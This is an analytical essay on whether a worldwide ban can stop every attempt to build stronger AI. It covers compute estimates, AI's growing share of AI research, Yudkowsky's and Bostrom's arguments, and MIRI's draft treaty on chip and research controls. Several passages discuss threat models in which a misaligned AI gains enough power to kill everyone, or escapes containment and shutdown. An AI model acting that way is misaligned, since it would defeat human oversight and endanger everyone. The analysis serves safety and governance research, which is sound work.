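# Stopping Every Builder of a Stronger AI Versus Building One Once

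## What a stronger successor is and what it takes to build one

A ban on building stronger artificial intelligence has to stop everyone who might try, whereas building it takes only one successful project. Some writers conclude from this asymmetry that prevention must eventually fail. Others answer that governments can stop every attempt by controlling a few scarce inputs, or that a ban can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attempt.

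### Successors, builders and routes

A successor is an AI system substantially more capable than the strongest one in existence at the time, whether people build it, or AI, or both together. The yardstick moves, since each successor becomes the system that the next one must beat. The public may not even know where the yardstick stands. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, completed training runs for three models between July and October 2026 that it had not released by early November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

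Superintelligence is a narrower term that means AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Most proposed bans target superintelligence, so they leave developers free to build any successor short of it.

A builder is any state, company, group or AI system that tries to make a successor. A route is a particular combination of builder, source of computing power and method. A company that trains a model in its own data centre follows one route, the same company renting chips abroad follows another, and a state trying to improve a stolen copy of an existing model follows a third. A covert project is an attempt that the builder hides from those who enforce a ban. Counting routes rather than builders makes prevention look like a larger task, but routes overlap. Where many routes depend on an input that few suppliers control, that input is a chokepoint, and one control on it affects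 them all. Overlap also allows common-cause failure, in which one event makes many attempts, or many defences, fail together.

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer named two ways that individual efforts can combine to provide something everyone shares. The first is a weakest-link structure. On a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall in front of their own plot, water comes in at the lowest stretch, so walls of heights x₁, x₂, … xₙ protect the island only up to min(x₁, … xₙ). The second is a best-shot structure. When several batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit saves the city, so the result depends only on the best effort, max(x₁, … xₙ). Preventing a stronger AI resembles the sea wall, and building one resembles the batteries. The fit is loose, because builders are mostly rivals with no common purpose, and a ban has to last for years while a flood is over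 in a night.

### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the strongest of its day. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work of making one into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). Both require chips, electricity, algorithms, data, skilled people and time.

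Training means making small adjustments to a model's weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers, until the model predicts its training data well and does its practice tasks correctly. The finished product is a file containing these weights. Anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model, which means computing answers while the weights stay fixed.

Engineers measure the work of training and running a model in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or multiplication. By a common rule of thumb, the main stage of training takes 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of weights in use at each step and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Running the model takes about 2 × N operations per token, so training on 30 trillion tokens takes as much arithmetic as running the finished model over 90 trillion. A builder with enough chips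 to train a frontier model therefore has enough to run a great many copies of it.

No developer publishes the training compute of its strongest model. One outside guess, based on Anthropic's total supply of computing power, is that training Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, took around 10²⁷ FLOP. The long-run trend in the size of training runs suggests about the same number.

Analysts count hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, whichever chips supply it. At its peak an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training. A real run might get 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. At that rate, 10²⁷ operations take about 29 million chip-days, which is 290,000 H100-equivalents working for 100 days. This estimate rests on a guess and could easily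 be off by a factor of two or three. It also leaves out the experiments that researchers run beforehand.

An H100 draws about 700 watts, or roughly double that with servers, networking and cooling included, so 290,000 of them need about 400 megawatts, the output of a mid-sized power station. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt and would need less power for the same computation.

Chips can move from one project to another within days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a case from August 2026, when the company restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work analysed, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The chips assigned to OpenAI's other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up about 85 per cent of the loss and left the total almost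 unchanged. This is a small example of how a ban on one route to stronger AI could shift chips to other routes.

Algorithms are the methods for designing the network, training it, and keeping hundreds of thousands of chips busy at once. They have no natural unit, so analysts measure improvements by the compute they save and call this saving algorithmic progress. For example, if better methods halve the arithmetic needed for a given capability, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP becomes one of 5 × 10²⁶. Anthropic describes most algorithmic progress as incremental, with ideas on the scale of the Transformer (the network design behind current frontier models) arriving years apart.

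The training data consists of text, code and images, together with practice tasks that a computer can mark. Openly released models of 2024 and 2025 trained on very roughly 15 to 40 trillion tokens, and a 2026 frontier run probably uses at least as many. Perhaps several hundred researchers and engineers form the core of the effort, inside a company of thousands. The main training stage probably lasts a few months, though a company can choose to delay it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had delayed this stage for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and what its makers intend). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reproduces his post.

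Building a stronger successor requires a long series of steps to go right inside one organisation. OpenAI describes research as a chain in which people design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and merge what works into the main training run. The contest among builders is best-shot, meaning that one builder's success is enough, but each builder faces a weakest-link problem, because a failure at any step can hold up the whole project.

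### How much of the work AI already does

People have been handing parts of that series over to AI. The end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human involvement. Well before then, automation could change how many people a project needs and how fast it moves.

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic's research results are more informative because they separate carrying out an experiment from choosing one. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the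 same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

The gap in judgement between Claude and human researchers is still wide. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments at which a researcher had chosen poorly, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time.

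In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 per cent of the work was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and that none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents (copies of a model that work through tasks on their own) were active at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard way to make such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's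 work carries a risk.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. At Anthropic, agents work six hours for every hour employees work, according to the company's workforce study, which NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* summarises. Hours are a poor measure of who controls the work, though. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

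These are all companies' reports about themselves, and they measure activity more than progress, but evidence on whether the next model will arrive sooner shifted during the autumn. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for such acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. To meet it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research must be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs. In September, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document released with the model) that it had found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, gives the card's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

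On 5 November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, released an estimate based on 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal test scores and staff. According to figures quoted in The Indian Express, METR estimated that scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. If that means 80 per cent of the extra progress, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

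Staff using Anthropic's best internal model told METR that they were about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. That is compatible with a doubling of overall pace. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, speeding up a share p of a process by a factor s speeds up the whole by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s). A twelvefold gain on 55 per cent of the work therefore roughly doubles the overall pace, because the other 45 per cent takes as long as before. This calculation is only an illustration, since the two figures cover different periods and people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

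The estimate of a doubling is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The tasks behind it mostly have clear right answers, unlike much of research. Still, Anthropic has moved towards METR's view. On 10 November it stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the doubling threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, in which the company judged, with stated uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of mid-July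 had already met it.

Outsiders can check little of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". METR's visit only partly improved on that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Critics cited no better access than METR had, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports their complaint that the nonprofit depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the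 details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

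## The view that prevention eventually fails

On the pessimistic view, a ban on stronger AI can delay a dangerous system but can't prevent one forever. The best-known advocate of this view is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He and others who hold this view mostly write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across all fields at least as well as people. They fear an AGI powerful enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong.

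The argument does not assume that most builders are reckless, or that governments enforce a ban badly at the start. Its premises are these:

1. Many actors could try to build a dangerously strong AI (a claim about the number of actors).
2. The means of building one spread and get cheaper, so more actors become capable over time (a claim about what builders can copy).
3. Some attempts will go unseen, or come to light too late to stop (a claim about detection).
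4. At least one capable actor will be willing to go ahead (a claim that gets stronger as the number of actors rises).
5. One success is enough, and nobody can undo it.

On this view, someone eventually builds the dangerous system, whatever a ban achieves in its first years. The argument depends on an unstated condition, that the chance of success in any given year stays above some fixed level, however low. Enough time then makes success almost certain, but it may not if the yearly chance keeps shrinking.

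### How the means spread

In item 4 of *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect catastrophe, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that the number of actors capable of building dangerous AI will keep growing. People can't just decide not to build AGI, he writes, because GPUs (the chips on which developers train AI) are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Weaker and weaker actors will then follow, each with a smaller share of the world's computing power. If all the powerful actors hold back together, he argues, they only postpone the deadline. He gives no calculation for either figure, but the argument would hold with quite different ones as long as the number of capable actors keeps rising.

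Progress in hardware and software lets more actors build a stronger AI. Cheaper chips increase the compute an actor can afford, while better algorithms reduce the compute it needs. On the rough estimate in the previous section, a frontier training run in 2026 occupies 290,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for the same result five times, about 9,000 chips will be enough, which is within reach of many companies and most governments. After fifteen halvings, nine chips will be enough. That could take years or generations, depending on how fast algorithms improve.

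In a written discussion with an invited group in September 2021, Yudkowsky said he expected DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, to build the technology first and somebody else to follow within another year. After two years, he expected it to start reaching Facebook's AI laboratory, home hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal code from one another.

Theft matters because copying a finished system takes far less work than building one. Yudkowsky imagined a company in which 150 people know the key ideas and every system administrator has access to the code and the models. Some of the 150 would discuss the ideas over a beer, and people of doubtful loyalty would copy the files once a crisis was obvious. He also described how researchers give away a lead voluntarily. They start with a quiet internal result, then announce it, publish a paper on the method, release the code and finally release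 the model. Each step brings them more prestige and leaves their competitors less to work out. Leading companies have since closed some of these channels. Anthropic defended its redactions to METR's report by saying that the details would help others go faster, which shows that at least one of these companies takes the problem seriously.

### How attempts escape control

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gives a fuller account of why governments might fail to catch every attempt. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and so far nobody has drawn one.

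Bostrom illustrates a black ball by changing one fact about nuclear physics. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. In Bostrom's version, Szilard finds that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. He could ask his colleagues to stop publishing, but he would persuade few of them without explaining why, and explaining would spread the secret. If the US government then closed every university physics department, the students and staff who lost their field would speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. An opponent of the ban would publish the secret, a disgruntled employee would let it slip, or spies would carry it abroad. Even if none of this happened, scientists in other countries would make the same discovery independently. Controls on materials would also fail, since glass, metal and batteries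 are already in every town.

Bostrom describes the world as being in a "semi-anarchic default condition" with three features. States can't watch their own populations closely enough to stop every individual or small group. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves this condition. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

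The history of real nuclear weapons is a reason not to apply the argument to AI too quickly. Making a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are hard to produce. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, as Bostrom notes, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and there was no sign that a non-state group had ever had one. Knowledge of the physics spread widely, but the weapons did not, because the material was scarce. Much of the pessimistic argument therefore depends on whether AI chips are more like glass, which is easy to get, or more like enriched uranium.

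The economist Robin Hanson doubts the broader trend people often warn about, in which guns, germs, computer hacking and the like let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply on his blog, he says he has yet to see a data series showing this for any of them. The objection is fair, but it doesn't refute the claim about AI, which needs its own evidence. A fall in the compute needed for a given capability would support only the premise that the means become easier to obtain, and wouldn't show whether enforcers can see who is using them.

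Yudkowsky's case rests more on weak enforcement than on hidden projects. In the 2021 discussion, he claimed that neither a handful of cooperating AI projects nor a handful of major governments could stop somebody else from building AGI within three months or two years, unless the governments were willing to start nuclear wars over it. On this account, the enforcers may know who is building AGI and still lack the will to stop them.

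### Why someone will be willing

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, applies the premise about willingness to companies. In *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (2023), he claims that if fifty random large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one would. He calls this a weak claim about society, meaning that it takes little to make it true. If the companies decided independently, a 4.5 per cent chance for each would make it 90 per cent likely that at least one went ahead. But the claim assumes that fifty companies already have the capability, which a ban is meant to prevent. It therefore supports the premise that somebody will be willing, but not the premise that many actors will be able.

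The company that goes ahead needn't be malicious. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected many builders to proceed because the technology seemed exciting or profitable and they didn't believe that it would destroy the world. Even builders who care only about the common good can produce the same result, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show with a simple model. Suppose N agents can each take some action on their own. Its true value to the world, V, is negative, but none of them knows V. Each estimates it with a random error, and acts if the estimate comes out positive. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, the probability that a given agent wrongly acts is 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of them does is

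P = 1 − F(−V)ᴺ.

If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and V = −1, so that the harm is as large as a typical error, a single agent wrongly acts about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts rises to about 50 per cent with four agents, 58 per cent with five, and 97 per cent with twenty. The paper calls this effect a curse because the most optimistic agent decides for everyone. It has the same form as the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the prize.

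The result depends heavily on how obvious the danger is. If V = −3, so that the harm is three times the typical error, even fifty agents produce a mistaken action only about 6.5 per cent of the time. Convincing evidence of danger would therefore strongly restrain builders who mean well. The formula also treats the errors as independent, but builders who read the same research and talk to one another will tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes can reduce the chance that a lone optimist goes ahead, or they can lead all the builders to go ahead together.

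Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse also works in reverse. When everyone must agree, one mistaken refusal can block something worthwhile, as when a treaty takes effect only after every signatory ratifies it. A ban on building AI could face both problems, since one overcautious government could hold up the agreement and one overconfident company could break it.

Some people do want destruction, and Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual". He estimates that halving their number would cut the risk from easily used weapons of mass destruction by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many willing people it would take to devastate civilisation. If a new technology is about equally likely to let one person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, then the number of attackers needed could lie anywhere across roughly four powers of ten.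 Halving the supply of attackers makes a difference only if the number needed lies between half the supply and all of it, which is about 0.3 of one power of ten, or some 8 per cent of the range. Otherwise there are either still enough attackers or there were never enough. The same reasoning applies to reckless AI builders if a single one is enough to devastate civilisation.

### Why one success is enough

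*AGI Ruin* argues that developers can learn from the failures of weak systems, but that the first failure of an AI strong enough to kill everyone would leave nobody to try again. This is a claim about alignment and how much power a misaligned AI could gain. Someone who expects people to be able to contain such an AI or switch it off has no reason to accept that claim.

The claim is also false of most successors. Companies have released stronger models many times without ending the world. A company can withdraw a model, but nobody can withdraw the knowledge that it works or the copies of its weights that are already outside the company's control. So even a violation that produces a modest successor might permanently make later attempts easier. The full premise applies only to a system past some threshold of danger, and nobody knows where that threshold is.

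### What its holders conclude

People who accept most of these premises recommend very different things. In 2022 Yudkowsky concluded that somebody must build an aligned AGI first and use it for a "pivotal act", a single large intervention that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example in *AGI Ruin* is burning all GPUs, which he says he does not advocate but uses to indicate how much power such an act would need. He argues that an AI weak enough to be safe without alignment would be too weak to stop the other builders, so his proposal still depends on alignment, which he considered far from solved.

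Bostrom denies that the vulnerable world hypothesis implies doom. He considers stopping all technological development unrealistic and ruinous, but thinks it can make sense to avoid particular lines of research, or to slow them until protective technologies arrive. General protection would require preventive policing able to stop any individual and global governance able to bind any state. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors in real time. At about 140 dollars per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could entrench a tyranny, and does not say whether the protection would be worth it.

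Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for well-meaning actors. Anyone who could act alone should become more reluctant to do so, by deliberating with the others, deferring to them or demanding stronger evidence. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if the estimated benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations when there are two agents, or one standard deviation when there are four. The principle doesn't restrain builders who don't care about the common good, and its record is doubtful even for those who do. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support the principle.

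Bensinger thinks a public panic might delay superintelligence by five years, or even twenty, which he would find amazing. But he would still expect catastrophe if it arrived in 2055 instead of 2035, because somebody would still have to solve alignment. Even so, he names uncertainty about how society will respond as one of his largest reasons for hope.

Others who expect secret projects to succeed eventually favour a temporary ban. They argue that as the capability spreads from the major powers to smaller states and private groups, governments will at some point have to resume development openly to stay ahead of a hidden competitor. This position at least avoids the common mistake of concluding that, because a ban can't last for ever, it can't delay anything. The five premises support the claim that a ban can't last for ever, but not the claim that it can't delay anything. Yudkowsky himself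 wrote, in a preface to the published transcript of the 2021 discussion, that a world that ends a year later is better than one that ends immediately.

### The exception for a worldwide halt

According to item 4 of *AGI Ruin*, restraint by the powerful actors lifts the time limit only if hardware and software progress both come to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth".

Let K be the most compute that an actor can put into a training run, and C the compute that a dangerous AI requires. The actor can build the AI once K ≥ C. Hardware progress raises K, and software progress lowers C. If only hardware progress stops, C keeps falling towards each actor's K unless it reaches a floor first. If only software progress stops, K keeps rising towards a fixed C. If both stop, neither enables any more actors to build the AI, and if they stop early enough, no actor can build it.

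Even a complete halt would not be enough, since K also depends on how long an actor will wait. At the rate assumed in the previous section, 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about eight years. A lasting ban would have to limit the use of existing chips as well as the production of new ones.

Yudkowsky has since become a prominent supporter of a ban. In March 2023 he called in Time magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a ceiling on compute that governments would lower as algorithms improved. This proposal doesn't contradict his earlier claim that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because a worldwide ban on these terms is an attempt to meet the condition in item 4.

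Yudkowsky changed his mind about how hard that condition is to meet. In 2021 he was sure that Earth would never shut down progress in its computing industry, as a world in his fiction had done. In another exchange that month, he judged that an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to gain significant time, and that governments would not come close to it. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, later partly persuaded him by arguing that advanced chips depend on a single supply chain. Locking down AI chips might then require only a First World War level of cooperation. Yudkowsky still didn't expect governments to agree, but he thought they should try, since he saw no more promising option.

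The supply chain for AI chips is central to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It notes that only a few firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, can make the chips, that one Dutch company, ASML, makes a key machine those firms need, and that even an advanced country would probably take more than a decade to replicate this chain. GPUs can still be everywhere, since many people can own a product that very few can make, but the supply chain weakens the argument that nobody can control chips because they are widespread.

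However, controlling chip factories mainly affects K. Governments can lower a ceiling on training compute as C falls, but only until the ceiling reaches machines that millions of people own for other purposes. To keep the ceiling above that level, they would also have to slow research on algorithms, which is why a draft agreement by MIRI researchers restricts certain research as well as chips. Research is harder to control than chip production because it needs no factory and a new idea can be sent in a short message.

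## The view that control of chips and research can stop every builder

People who think a ban can stop every builder believe that every route to a stronger AI passes through a set of chokepoints small enough to guard. They would be wrong if even one route bypassed all of these chokepoints.

Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that advanced AI, like a nuclear weapon, takes a large industrial process to build. He says governments can trace this process through a narrow supply chain and through data centres that use as much power as a small city.

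MIRI's technical governance team has worked out the idea in the most detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a commentary on each article. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, but nobody knows how much more progress would produce it, so the treaty forbids anything that materially advances towards it. In practice, this would block most successors too.

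### The chip supply chain

An AI chip begins as a design, usually one of Nvidia's. A factory then prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. For the finest layers of the most advanced chips, the factory needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project the pattern onto the wafer with light of a very short wavelength and which only ASML makes.

TSMC makes logic dies, the parts of the chip that do the arithmetic. Scher and colleagues put its share of the most advanced logic chips at around 90 per cent. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run. In a research seminar talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make all the logic dies. If he is right, governments could track new chips by recording what leaves those factories.

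A logic die also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the die busy. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. A factory then mounts the die and the memory side by side on a base with very dense wiring, a step called advanced packaging. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), no other packaging process matches TSMC's in both scale and yield (the share of units that work). Other firms then build the tested chips into servers for data centres.

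To get frontier chips without anyone knowing, a builder would have to make them in a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory, judge this infeasible because such a factory is too large and complex to hide, and they expect this to remain true for the coming years. The builder would also need machines from ASML, which knows its customers. A secret factory would become more practical if better algorithms could run on simpler chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten argue that it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

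But a state can also build chip factories openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. This chokepoint therefore works only if China accepts controls or remains unable to make enough good chips of its own. Taiwan complicates matters further because most AI chips come from there and China claims the island. The draft suggests following a precedent from nuclear inspection. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

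### Limits on training and the search for existing chips

The most obvious route to a successor is a larger training run. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about a thousandth of the rough estimate for a frontier run in 2026. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit compute instead. In his talk, Scher compared continued development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, so they set the limit low.

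A builder could avoid the limit by starting from an existing model. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using the published ones. The draft therefore limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, which rules out large modifications but still allows small ones.

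These limits do little if builders can train on chips that nobody checks. Under the draft, each country has 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and place it in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running efficiently would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 16 chips 2,000 years, but a thousand chips would reach the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days.

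For this reason the draft covers chips already in use as well as new ones. Scher and colleagues say the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, whatever their share of the total. They therefore reject the argument that tracking new chips is enough because these will soon far outnumber the old. They estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone. Governments would search for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, satellite images, interviews and whistleblowers. Scher was confident that this would find large data centres but unsure whether it would find small ones.

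Monitors would follow each new chip from the factory to a registered facility, so that no one could build a new hidden stock. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The draft also allows a cap on total production, so that no country can stockpile chips, leave the agreement and build a superintelligence before others can react.

Inspectors then have to make sure that nobody uses registered chips for banned training. One method is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. During a large training run, these groups process different data and must keep exchanging the changes they have calculated for the weights, whereas groups that run a finished model exchange much less. Slow connections would therefore make large training runs impractical while still letting people use existing models. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work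 and check that the results match. Scher described such methods as early-stage research and noted that better ways of training across distant sites could defeat the limits on connections. If verification fails, the draft requires operators to switch the chips off.

Owners could keep their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are, but the economic cost would still be large. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and hurting industry and financial markets. Scher contrasts this with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth around 10 billion dollars, whereas Nvidia's shares alone were worth 4 trillion in 2025. Sales and share values measure different things, but even in his adjusted guess, the AI industry is about thirty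 times as large as the market for those chemicals.

### Why the draft restricts research

Controlling chips alone can't stop every builder, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls each year to a third of what it was. To keep the same margin of safety, governments would have to lower the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. Eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

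Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A similar jump during a ban could make the thresholds unsafe with little warning. Researchers might also find an alternative to today's neural networks that needs far less compute, which would bypass the controls on chips.

The draft therefore prohibits or monitors research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts methods for training outside monitored facilities and work on better AI chips, because more efficient chips use less electricity and are easier to hide. Research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue.

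Enforcing these rules would depend on the fact that few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps several hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them, track their job changes, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 provides some precedent for secrecy rules, since it makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Whether that is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

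Ideas are harder to control than chips, so the research ban is the weakest part of the plan. By the same estimates, at least several million people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher calls verifying the ban one of the plan's weak points. Scher and colleagues add that work on an alternative approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

AI's growing share of research creates another gap. The draft lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that they could greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. A year later, Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. If models can do restricted research, inspectors must check what people use them for as well as whether anyone is training new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that such controls would be more invasive and verification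 might eventually become impossible.

The plan's demands for surveillance also worry people who fear authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the power to track researchers and centralise computing. They reply that the alternative is worse, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, possibly as few as one to ten people, might gain unrivalled power. This reply is less convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence is distant, because they would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that may never come.

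### The coalition and those who stay outside it

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, another actor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The two countries would therefore lead a coalition meant to include almost every country. They would be the first members of its executive council, which decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. Other countries would have a reason to join because only members could own significant numbers of AI chips.

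This arrangement protects the sovereignty of the two leading powers, the United States and China, more than that of other countries, and it weakens verification. A member that suspects a secret data centre can request a challenge inspection, and the country concerned must grant access within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council has to agree unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would raise suspicion but wouldn't show what was inside the building. The draft partly compensates by letting both countries keep spying on each other and giving them all the information the technical body collects.

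The coalition would first refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If one of those countries still worked towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Only members promise not to treat such attacks as aggression, so a country outside the agreement could still do so. It also remains an open question whether such threats would deter a nuclear power.

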